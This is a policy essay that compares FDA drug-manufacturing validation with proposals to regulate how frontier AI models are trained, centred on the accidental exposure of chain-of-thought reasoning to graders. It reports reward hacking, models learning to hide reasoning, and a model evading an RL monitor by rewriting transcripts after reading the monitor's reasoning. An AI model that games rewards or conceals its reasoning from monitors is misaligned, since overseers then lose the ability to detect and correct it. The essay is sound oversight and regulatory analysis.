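In 1989, FDA inspectors criticised Barr for problems including unvalidated manufacturing and cleaning processes and a failure to investigate bad test results. They returned in 1991 and again in February 1992, when they listed 75 criticisms at one plant and 47 at the other, many of them repeats. Barr disputed the findings. *BARR LABS' SEPTEMBER INSPECTION REPORTS CITE GMP VIOLATIONS*, an article in the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, reports that the company dismissed some as "trivial", including one about a single wrong letter in a lot number. Barr also cited observers who believed that the FDA was punishing it for blowing the whistle in a recent generic-drug scandal.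 Barr sued the FDA in April 1992, and the government sued Barr in June.

The hearings produced more than 2,300 pages of testimony. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Wolin (1993) compared the two sides to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner", but found that Barr had clearly broken the law.

The main problem was how Barr handled failing test results. Until shortly before the case, it often threw out a failing result without adequate investigation if a repeat test passed. Under its newer procedure for chemical tests, Barr looked for a laboratory error and, if it found none, had two more analysts test the same sample. It released the batch if both new results passed and the average of all three did too. A government expert pointed out that Barr would therefore release a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91. In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets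 tested contained 64.8 per cent of the intended codeine, below the official standard's minimum of 75 per cent. Barr tested fifty more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch.

This practice also undermined Barr's claim to have validated all sixty of its current products. The claim relied on retrospective validation, in which a firm uses the records of past batches to show that a process is reliable. Such a study proves little if the firm has left out the failures. Wolin allowed firms to exclude results only when a proper investigation had traced them to an error by an analyst or operator. He called studies of five batches unacceptable and told firms to aim for twenty to thirty, but declined to set a minimum.

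Wolin read the 1978 rule as requiring firms to verify their written procedures, and he equated this verification with process validation. The FDA's earlier approval of Barr's procedures was no defence.

Wolin did not accept all of the FDA's arguments. The agency had claimed that a batch failed if any single result fell outside the specification, and on that basis calculated failure rates of up to 44.4 per cent for Barr's products. Wolin rejected this definition because laboratory errors can also produce such results. He also rejected the agency's view that firms must take blend samples from the mixer rather than the drum. The rules, which he described as broad and sometimes vague, did not specify where to take them. In effect, a judge was deciding, with the help of expert witnesses, the methods that the FDA had left open in 1978.

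Wolin refused to shut Barr down, partly because the company had improved so much under the threat of the lawsuit. He stopped it from distributing 24 products until it had validated them. It could keep selling another 15 during validation if it retested existing batches and followed the court's procedures for new ones. He ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government had challenged.

Barr then revalidated, and the FDA eventually declared it in compliance. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs* reports that the firm had by then reintroduced more than nine products and planned to bring back only those worth the money. A later consent order required Barr to report every out-of-specification result on a reintroduced product for two years after the FDA approved the product's return, according to Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED*.

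### What moved the firms

Deaths produced the fastest changes, mostly by prompting Congress and the FDA to act. The elixir led to a new law within a year. Sulfathiazole led directly to new controls across the industry. The intravenous fluids led to a rule that was proposed about three years after the last American outbreak and never took effect. When no new disaster put pressure on the FDA, as with validation for ordinary tablets, the agency took from 1978 to 1987 to publish a guideline and until 1993 to win a ruling.

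Court defeats mattered because they removed the option of waiting. While the first suit was undecided, a manufacturer could hope to defend its own methods case by case, but after 1981 it no longer could. Barr held out through at least four years of FDA criticism, and Wolin concluded that the threat of litigation had finally prompted Barr's overhaul.

Inspections had more effect when the FDA was willing to keep inspectors at a plant or take the firm to court. The year-long visits changed what firms did, if the FDA's account is right, but the agency could not afford to continue them. After routine visits that carried no penalty, more than half of the reinspections in 1971 ended in another list of violations.

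Some large companies also wanted the rules enforced. Williams, who spent years introducing GMP at Richardson-Merrell's plants around the world, told an FDA interviewer in 1989 that strict enforcement "was good for my company" because it was already trying to comply and hoped its competitors would have to do the same. Junod quotes Beebe, who similarly thought it unfair to the law-abiding majority that others could profit from breaking the rules until the FDA caught them. These are the recollections of two men, and Williams admitted that the rules might have seemed sensible to him because "all the good companies were able to adapt to them". But they are consistent with the 1976 comments, in which most manufacturers argued over particular provisions and mainly the smaller firms opposed the changes outright.

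## The case for requiring validated training processes

The most direct argument that AI developers need better processes is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published in 2026 by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Redwood's researchers were worried about how much of a developer's safety evidence depends on training having gone as planned, although they did not think the accidents had made Anthropic's models dangerous.

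A developer judges a model by running capability and alignment tests and reading its chain of thought, but these measurements are informative only if training did not optimise the model against them. A model trained on examples that resemble an alignment test may learn to recognise tests, and penalising the cheating a developer notices may leave the cheating it misses. Every safety assessment therefore includes a claim that the developer held out of training what it meant to hold out. Redwood's researchers write that without good grounds for that claim, a developer's "safety assessments will become untrustworthy". More testing of the finished model may not help, because training pushes a model to look good and can hide the signs of a fault without removing its effects.

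The researchers expect the problem to grow as AI systems do more of the development and people have less time to check each piece of work. Current AI systems mainly try to do well on whatever someone might check, so they are likely to miss an error of this kind, and future ones might undermine safety work on purpose. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that, as early as the start of 2027, the company's AI systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that work on AI.

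Anthropic has accepted part of the criticism. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think the errors posed significant risks in Mythos Preview, but it wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood's researchers asked Anthropic to fix its processes and did not call for a law. They also conceded that the accidents might not be typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company relied little on the chain of thought in its risk report and had not made protecting it a top priority. Their argument supports a legal requirement only if developers will do too little on their own. The essay offers some support for this, estimating that a few hours' work would have revealed the main fault before it reached Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's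 *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after OpenAI found a similar error, adds that companies that cannot reliably prevent such mistakes will impose large risks on other people as well as on themselves, which is the usual reason for regulating an industry.

### Safety engineers and auditors

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering. It concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. AI developers have begun to use them too, but tend to build the argument at the end of development, from tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development,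 "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing how an engine copes with a bird strike is only one step among many. An AI safety case would likewise begin before training, for example when managers decide whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to follow.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that independent auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge its developer, which may also have dozens of checkpoints, customer variants and internal research models, some of them riskier. The paper proposes four levels of scrutiny. At the lowest, auditors mostly accept the company's own statements about how it trains its models. At the next, they see samples of the training logs and records of computing use, and interview staff to find out whether practice matches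 policy.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a test just before release would come too late if, during development, someone stole the model or it escaped its developer's control. It also argues that documenting risk management would lower costs as well as raise safety.

None of these proposals amounts to process validation in the pharmaceutical sense, and some of their supporters would not welcome it. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its context. Critics of safety cases, including Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, worry that developers would polish arguments instead of collecting evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and drug makers produced much of it when they treated validation as a matter of writing up three batches. The most defensible version of the proposal would therefore have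 the regulator decide what a developer must show and let the developer decide how, which is roughly how the FDA now approaches validation.

### The FDA's three stages

The FDA calls its stages process design, process qualification and continued process verification.

In **process design**, a firm develops the manufacturing process and learns what can disrupt it. Staff vary several inputs together, such as particle size and blending time, to learn which ones matter and how they interact. They can do this on a small scale and without full GMP conditions, but the FDA wants them to record which variables they studied and why they judged some of them significant. The firm then chooses its controls, which might mean buying more uniform powder, or measuring each delivery and adjusting the blending. It ends up with a draft master record that sets limits for each step. The FDA cautions that small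 experiments rarely show the full variation of commercial production, so the firm has to understand how well they represent the real process.

An AI developer would do this work with small training runs and older models. Anthropic has done something close to this by deliberately training misaligned models to see how easily the production process could go wrong. It found that small modifications did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But the models were much less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says significantly limits its confidence that the finding still holds. Drug makers have the same difficulty when they move from a laboratory mixer to a factory one, but AI models can also gain new abilities when they are scaled up.

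In **process qualification**, the firm first shows that each machine matches its design and works across its whole operating range, under a realistic load and through the stoppages and restarts of normal production. It then runs the process at commercial scale with its ordinary staff. A written protocol, approved beforehand, sets the conditions, the tests, the number of samples, the pass limits and how to handle deviations. The firm takes more samples than in routine production and may not leave out an unfavorable result without a documented scientific reason. Its final report states clearly whether the process is under control. The 2011 guidance does not specify how many batches the firm must run.

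A developer's equipment includes its graders, training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model practises during RL), monitors and restart software. The FDA's interest in restarts is relevant to a pipeline like K2's, which had many rollbacks. Anthropic has tested a central component of the system that monitors for misbehaviour during RL. It caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) often enough for each to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the transcripts repeatedly and read the monitor's reasoning between attempts, about 40% of the tested hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic's other main safeguard, a check of the environments before training, found numerous faults and missed some, but the company has not measured how well it works.

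The commercial-scale trial is harder to copy, because a full-size training run usually produces the model that the developer intends to release. Drug rules have an exception for a similar case, when a firm rarely makes a drug, perhaps because few patients need it or because it is radioactive and decays quickly. The firm may then release a batch before the qualification study is complete, but the batch must still pass its own release criteria and the firm must follow up complaints quickly. The FDA expects firms to use this exception rarely, but a frontier developer would need it for almost every model.

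During **continued process verification**, which covers routine production, staff collect data on ingredients, process and product. They look for trends, trying not to overreact to single events or miss a slow drift. The extra sampling continues until the firm knows how much the process normally varies. Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen include change control, staff retraining and corrective action in this stage. A planned change needs a description, a rationale, an implementation plan and the quality unit's approval, and the firm may have to return to the design or qualification stage. For an AI developer, this stage would cover monitoring training runs and comparing successive models.

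### One rule through all the stages

The rule that no grader may see the chain of thought is a good test case for validation, because it protects a way of monitoring the model. When OpenAI gave a monitor access to a model's reasoning on programming tasks, the monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. During training, the model found two reward hacks that worked in nearly all of its environments. A grader that penalised such reasoning could have taught the model to hide it, leaving OpenAI without this warning.

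The written specification has to say whether "grader" includes the filters that select examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the filters used for Mythos Preview saw the reasoning of earlier models, which Anthropic lists as an exception to its policy. The specification also has to say whether "chain of thought" includes reasoning that a model writes in its answer instead of in the field meant for thinking. One of the Redwood researchers suspects that the blurred boundary between the two has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did. Writing the rule down would have been useful in itself, since the Redwood essay attributes an earlier exposure, in Opus 4, to unclear priorities about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid such exposure at all.

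The specification also needs a limit on exposure. According to the trading platform Webull, Anthropic aims to keep it below 0.1% of training episodes. But a fault in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of episodes, and Redwood's researchers thought it could still have mattered because it came near the end of training. A sensible limit would therefore be stricter for the last part of a run.

The design should make the rule hard to break. A developer could use one shared program to remove the reasoning from every transcript before any grader receives it, so that the people who build environments don't have to do it themselves. Redwood's researchers guess, in what they call wild speculation, that Anthropic had many groups building environments in parallel and nobody responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning.

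For the qualification test, they suggest taking a random sample of transcripts, altering only the chain of thought, and grading each transcript again. If the grader cannot see the reasoning, the score should stay the same. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so the developer would first grade unaltered transcripts repeatedly to measure that noise.

The test can detect only reactions to the alterations the developer makes. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish would expose a grader that responds to its general quality, but a grader might react only to something rare, such as an admission of cheating, so the developer should insert some of those too. Noise can also hide an effect, as Redwood Research explains in its review of OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no clear difference. But two graders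 that cannot see the reasoning might still disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly, so the comparison could miss an effect on 1% of scores. Over a very large training run, even a smaller effect might teach a model to keep quiet about something. I would therefore also want the developer to read exactly what each grader received. If that includes the reasoning, the developer has broken the rule, whether or not the score changed.

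Change control would keep a new environment out of the run until it had passed these checks. Developers do add environments late. After testing an early version of Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic added several that penalised the model for behaviour such as escalating its own access privileges or using destructive workarounds, because, it said, earlier training had not covered such situations well enough. It did not tune the new environments against its evaluations, and it left out any reward for finishing the task because such a reward could have encouraged the model to misbehave more discreetly. This explanation covers much of what the FDA would expect in the rationale for a change. A validated process would also require the chain-of-thought test and approval from someone outside the team that built the environment.

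Sampling during the run catches what gets past these controls. If a share *p* of grader inputs contains the chain of thought, a random sample of *n* inputs has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. With *p* at 8%, as in Mythos Preview, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include one, provided the reviewer knew to look for it. With *p* at 0.01%, the chance falls to about 1%, and the developer would need roughly 30,000 inputs to reach 95%, so a program would have to read them.

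Developers will want to stop sampling once it turns up nothing new. For a time, Anthropic reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for consistency with its constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave. It stopped in 2026 because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. The FDA allows drug makers to sample less, but only once they have enough data to estimate normal variation.

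When sampling finds an exposed chain of thought, the developer has a deviation to investigate. Staff would suspend the environment, use the logs to find every affected episode, and look for other environments that share the faulty code. They could then resume from a checkpoint saved before the fault, or carry on and give the model's reasoning less weight as evidence. The corrective action should prevent the whole class of error. Redwood's researchers criticize Anthropic for not reworking its process after the smaller Opus 4.6 fault. OpenAI did better. It built a system that detects such exposure automatically, and found its own error by scanning past training runs with it.

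The investigation should also cover later models. Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of an old one, so a tendency to leave things out of the reasoning could be passed on. When a drug maker finds a bad lot of filler, it uses its batch records to trace every batch that contains it. A developer would likewise need to know which models were trained on the outputs of which others.

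### What a training-run record would hold

| Entry | Contents | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data versions | Exact datasets, filters and proportions, and any earlier models that wrote part of the text | Which models learned from a faulty source |
| Code version | The training and grading programs in use at each point in the run | When a bug entered |
| Settings | Planned values, order of stages and mix of environments, with every later change | Whether the run followed the plan |
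| Grader inputs | What each grader received and the score it gave, in full or as a random sample | Whether a grader saw the chain of thought |
| Interventions | The change, the observation behind it, and the person or AI system that made it | Why the run departed from the plan |
| Checkpoints | Identifier, time, and the checkpoint it continued from | Where to resume after a fault |
| Deviations | What happened, the episodes affected, the cause and the corrective action | Whether the same fault has come back |
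| Release approval | Who approved release, on what evidence, and with which deviations unresolved | Who accepted the remaining risk |

Software can write most of these entries, as in the K2 logs, but people or AI systems have to supply the reasons for interventions and the judgement about release. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for these in release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers. They also suggest using statistical signatures to confirm that the model in use is the one the auditors examined. Without that check, a perfect record might describe a different model.

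Anthropic has a related goal. By January 2027, it wants to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

### What needs no repeatability, and what is missing

A developer can do most of this even if it could never produce the same model twice. It can write the rule, test the graders, control changes, sample the run, investigate deviations and sign the release. These steps concern whether one run followed its plan, and the evidence comes from that run. European drug regulators already accept something similar. Margetts and Lundsberg-Nielsen describe an alternative to traditional validation in which a firm establishes sound controls during development and then monitors production continuously. But a developer with one flagship model cannot get evidence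 that the process works *consistently*.

AI development lacks some other parts of the drug system, such as a quality unit with the power to block a release, but a regulator could create them.

Specifying what makes a model safe is a much harder problem. Without a complete specification, a developer could prove that it followed its training process but not that the process produces a safe model.

Supporters of validated training can cite the FDA guidance in reply. The agency considers close process control essential when sampling cannot reliably detect a problem, as with viral contamination, and when nobody can fully characterise the product or define its quality attributes. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours in pre-release testing "remains challenging".

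I think this is a good reason to control training closely, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure how much deception a training step adds or removes. A drug maker that cannot find a rare virus in the finished product can still run a small-scale study to measure how much virus a purification step removes. The rule about graders has a more modest justification, because it keeps the chain of thought useful as evidence. A regulator could impose that rule without first defining a safe model.

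## The cases for judging the finished model and for leaving methods to developers

Many people who want oversight of frontier AI do not want a regulator to examine training. Some would test the finished model before release and let the developer choose how to make it. Others would leave both methods and release decisions largely to developers, because they regard training as research and think it is too early to write rules for it.

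### Judging a model by what it does

The public is exposed to the model, not the training run. A developer can keep perfect records and still release a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers, and careless records hurt nobody if the model is safe. On this view, a regulator should find out what the model can do and need not care how the developer trained it.

The argument for judging the finished product is stronger for AI than for drugs, because copies of a weights file, unlike tablets, are identical. Tests of the finished product also remain valid when methods change. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a network works regardless of the order in which its developer ran the stages of training.

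Tests for hacking, at least, are fairly objective. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a software vulnerability or fails to, which gives a regulator a basis for a threshold. The article acknowledges that tests for other harms, such as help with a bioweapon, are more contested. A drug compound has a known formula, whereas a model's behaviour changes with further fine-tuning, what users type and the systems it connects to.

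### A licence to train as well as to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full scheme for approval regulation, under which a firm cannot sell a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments. The scheme borrows mainly from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft types. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, an amount of computing that no model had reached when the report came out.

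Although the aim is to control release, the duties begin before training. A developer would apply for permission to train and submit a full specification of the model and its data, the computing planned for each stage, the developer's security arrangements, and forecasts of the model's test scores at successive checkpoints. Inspectors would check that the run matched the application. If the scores fell outside the forecast range, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps tighten security. An oversight board could pause the run, for example if the model had matched the best existing models a third of the way through and looked likely to improve much further.

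During training, the agency and the developer would agree on requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the agency would decide whether the model had passed.

This is in some ways stricter than process validation, since a drug maker needs no permit to begin experimenting. Inspectors would compare the run with the approved data, so the K2 team might have had to justify changing its data mixture nearly halfway through. But the duties during training are mainly meant to prevent theft and catch unexpected capabilities. If a grader could read the chain of thought, every test score might still fall within the forecast range, and inspectors would have no particular reason to check what the grader could read.

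The hardest part is writing the list of requirements. Aircraft requirements can be very exact. For example, a twin-engined airliner at 400 feet above the take-off surface must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. *Certified Safe* has no such list for AI. It recommends specific, testable requirements that together cover every serious risk, but warns that very specific ones can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. It cites *An FDA for AI?* (2024) on this difficulty. That paper, by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of drug regulation at the FDA, discusses both the pitfalls and the plausibility of approving frontier models in this way.

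### "Just like an FDA drug"

The idea reached the White House in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved alarmingly good at finding software vulnerabilities. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) reported.

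Hassett's comparison was with drug approval, not drug manufacturing controls. A review of that kind would have assessed whether Mythos was safe to release, but not whether its training had gone as planned, so it would not have covered the accidental exposure of the model's chain of thought.

Technology companies and other White House officials pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The administration then drafted a voluntary scheme and invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies.

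President Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It is narrower than the public debate suggests. It tells agencies to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Developers who take part may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. The scheme would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking, and it would not cover how developers train their models.

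Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security describes this clause as an addition to the May draft, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had quoted it from a leaked copy of that draft a week before the signing. The review period did shrink, from 90 days to 30. According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks used that phrase because developers could now take part without delaying a release.

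Sacks also wrote, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, which overstates the clause. The clause prevents anyone from citing this part of the order as authority for a licence, but Congress could still create one and officials could use other powers.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the models went offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

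### What the developers proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal law that June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

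In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper. The deadline makes this worse, because the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Developers would still have to disclose the findings and might be liable for severe harm, but Khan notes that liability would not undo a catastrophe.

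Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further, proposing that large developers test for four kinds of catastrophic risk and that an independent evaluator publish a review of their risk assessment. Legislators could also let an agency fine a developer or forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation. To limit abuse of these powers, the framework suggests that legislators could require the agency to go to court first, or let it act only on a fixed list of violations and never on its own estimate of the risk.

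| Proposal | Models covered | Could the government stop a release? | Duties during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Permission to start, inspections, tests at checkpoints, possible pauses |
| White House order | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | No, taking part is voluntary | None |
| OpenAI | "The most capable", with the threshold left open | No | Security for unreleased weights, and annual audits of internal controls |
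| Anthropic | Above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with large AI revenue or research spending | Yes, under the options offered to legislators | Security across the whole development environment |

Neither company proposed rules on how to train a model. The audits OpenAI proposed would come closest, because they would cover a developer's internal controls and governance. But they would mostly check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so a developer that had made few commitments about training would face little scrutiny of it.

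### What release tests would miss

Supporters of validated training reply that a test is informative only if training has not taught the model to pass it. They can also point out that Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems speeding up their own development, two of the four dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate. A misleading test result would matter most for these two dangers.

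Checks before release can also come too late. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in remarks carried by the advocacy group Encode, said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Extra hurdles before release would do nothing about those risks, and would lengthen the period in which a company has a powerful model that outside experts cannot examine. Rules on training would apply during at least part of that period. A regulator could also supervise internal use without setting rules for training.

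People who would leave developers alone worry more about delay. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares development cycles of a few months with the five to nine years the FAA takes to review a new aircraft. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the voluntary scheme, doubted that CAISI had enough staff for it, since developers had recently released six models in three months. A 30-day limit reduces the delay but gives evaluators less time to find problems.

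### Training as research

A drug maker experiments first and validates the process afterwards. A frontier developer can't separate the two stages this way, because its largest experiment is usually also the production run. The K2 engineers worked out how to rescue their flagship model while they were training it, and then released it. If they had been required to validate the process beforehand, they would have needed the findings of an experiment they had not yet run.

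Good practice in AI development may also be too unsettled to put into law, whereas the FDA's first GMP rules could draw on methods already in use. In July 2025 Anthropic said AI safety practices were still in their early stages, with developers "actively researching best practices". Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. The company later praised California's frontier AI law for letting developers keep some flexibility in how they implement safety measures, as Anthropic itself preferred.

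A company that would have to obey the rules has an obvious interest in flexible ones. If evaluation methods go out of date that fast, the argument is at least as much a problem for release tests as for rules on training. But the worry about locking in methods too early is reasonable. A regulator who required the usual order of SFT and then RL would have outlawed the K2 flagship. Such mistakes can last. According to an essay in Lawfare, laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books, even when their sponsors present them as experiments.

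There is also a political danger. Castro argues that once a company needs permission to release a model, technical decisions become political. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War, and Castro thinks it would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Rules on training might give officials even more leverage, since a hostile inspector could write up many deviations in a run with as many rollbacks as K2's. Barr Laboratories suspected the FDA of punishing it in much this way.

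Sacks's main concern was China. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in a June 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He saw "very little evidence" for the catastrophes that would justify intervention, though he also described Mythos as at the level of a cyber weapon. Castro adds that foreign developers would keep releasing models whose weights anyone can download, so American rules would burden American firms without keeping the technology from determined attackers.

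Castro and Sacks were arguing against approval before release, so not all of their points apply to training. A program can log every change to a training run without delaying it, so the concern about lost months is weaker for record-keeping than for permits. The concern is stronger for change control if an engineer has to wait for a signature while thousands of processors sit idle.

### Replies to the research argument

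Supporters of validation can answer that a rule need not prescribe a method. The rule about graders and the chain of thought leaves the method to the developer, as many drug makers asked the FDA to do before 1978. Change control would also have let the K2 team alter its data halfway through, provided someone had approved the change.

The FDA won the right in court to require practices that few firms followed, so it did not need a consensus. OpenAI's automatic search for exposed chains of thought could likewise become a requirement, even if no other developer does the same. But protecting the chain of thought would achieve nothing if models stopped reasoning in text that people can read, so advocates of validation have good reason to accept an expiry date or a regular review for such a rule.

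Just Security replies that voluntary review reaches companies that are already cooperating but cannot constrain one that is reckless or decides to stop cooperating. This is a good argument for compulsory oversight, but it doesn't settle whether the requirement should be a test of the model or a rule about its training.

The export-control episode is more damaging, because it undermines the claim that having no rules keeps officials from interfering. The government took the models offline even though there was no approval law for it to abuse. It may have had a genuine security concern, since another company had reported a way around the safeguards on one of them. But according to *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured it was safe, and the company had to negotiate privately to have the controls lifted.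 Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and prone to capture by industry. He still concludes that the informal process was in some ways worse, because a regime set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

### Questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much delay to accept for a given gain in safety. Much of the rest depends on six questions that evidence from drug making and AI can help answer.

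1. Can tests of a finished product reveal a faulty process? If they usually can, regulators have little reason to inspect training. Supporters of validation expect the worst faults to get through, especially those that make a model look safer than it is.

2. Can a developer repeat a training run? If not, nobody can validate a pipeline in the pharmaceutical sense, which would strengthen the view that training is research.

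3. Did validation make drugs more reliable? The case for copying it is weak if drug failures did not fall, or if they fell for other reasons, such as better equipment.

4. Do records show what actually happened? Process rules depend on them heavily. An evaluator who tests a model directly relies on them less, but still has to know whether the developer trained the model on similar tests.

5. What does validation cost, and how many improvements do firms postpone or abandon because of it? A burden that a drug maker can spread over years of production might be too much for a model that its developer replaces within months.

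6. Whom do the rules favour? Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expected compulsory vetting to harm competition as well as innovation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

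## Whether testing the finished product reveals a faulty process

It is unsafe to assume that a bad process will always turn out a product that fails its tests, so a regulator can't rely on testing the product alone. The contaminated intravenous fluids of the early 1970s show why, and they led FDA officials to start asking for validation.

In 1976 the GAO sent Congress a report on recalls of large-volume fluids, which include intravenous drips, dialysis solutions and liquids for washing wounds. Between July 1965 and November 1975, manufacturers recalled 608 of these products (a count that includes some more than once) after distributing more than 43 million containers. Contamination was the reason for 459 of the recalls. Hospitals reported 54 deaths and 410 injuries associated with the contaminated products.

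FDA officials warned that "associated" does not mean "caused". A nurse can let bacteria in while changing a bottle or adding a drug to it, and the officials had been unable to tie any particular death to a particular product or hospital practice. Their best evidence was finding the same unusual organism in the patient and in the leftover fluid, which happened in only a few cases. A committee that studied these fluids under an FDA contract found that about 70 per cent of its 50 priority problems arose in hospitals and about 20 per cent in manufacturing. Those are percentages of types of problem, not of patients, and the four main manufacturers had seats on the committee.

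### Abbott's clean sterility records

A manufacturer of these fluids fills and seals the bottles, heats them in an autoclave (a pressurised steriliser), cools them and takes samples. In the usual sterility test, a laboratory puts some of the fluid in a nutrient medium and waits to see if anything grows.

In October 1970 a hospital official told the Center for Disease Control (CDC) about five cases of septicaemia, or blood poisoning, in patients who had received fluids from Abbott Laboratories. Other hospitals soon reported more. In January 1971 the FDA examined the sterility testing and control records at Abbott's plants in Illinois and North Carolina. It found nothing wrong with the testing and no sign that Abbott had distributed a contaminated lot.

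The CDC found microbes in several of the bottle caps and showed that simply handling a cap often moved the microbes into the fluid. By 19 March it had reports of about 300 septicaemia cases, and three days later the FDA asked Abbott to recall 105 products. The final count was 412 cases, 50 of them involving deaths, at 25 hospitals.

When FDA inspectors went back to the North Carolina plant, they found that Abbott took its sterility samples straight after the autoclave, before several later steps. On at least 25 occasions since the previous June, the water that cooled the sterilised bottles had contained more than 50 bacteria per millilitre, though Abbott's own limit was 20. A machine then rinsed the bottles with town water that the plant had not disinfected, and dried them with unfiltered air from a system that nobody had ever cleaned. If microbes got in at one of these steps, Abbott could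 have tested every bottle on the sampling trays without finding them.

Abbott disputed much of this. It told the GAO that investigators had collected many of the case reports by telephone and had rarely consulted the patients' own doctors. It also said the FDA had never identified a cause in Abbott's manufacturing. The government dropped its criminal charges against the firm and five senior officials in 1975. Abbott pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour, conspiracy to ship contaminated fluids, and paid a $1,000 fine.

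Abbott also said in its defence that the FDA had just finished nearly a year of inspections at the North Carolina plant under its Intensified Drug Inspection Program, and had written in January 1971 to call Abbott's practices admirable. Two months later, inspectors listed faults at the same plant. It should trouble supporters of process rules that the FDA had studied the process at length without seeing the problem, and saw it only after inspectors learned from the CDC's work on the caps what to look for.

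The FDA also did not use the CDC's samples as legal evidence. The law required tests by the official procedures of the *United States Pharmacopeia*, the national book of drug standards, and the CDC had used its own methods. One FDA official conceded that the CDC's methods might have been better.

### Cutter's unproven sterilisation cycle

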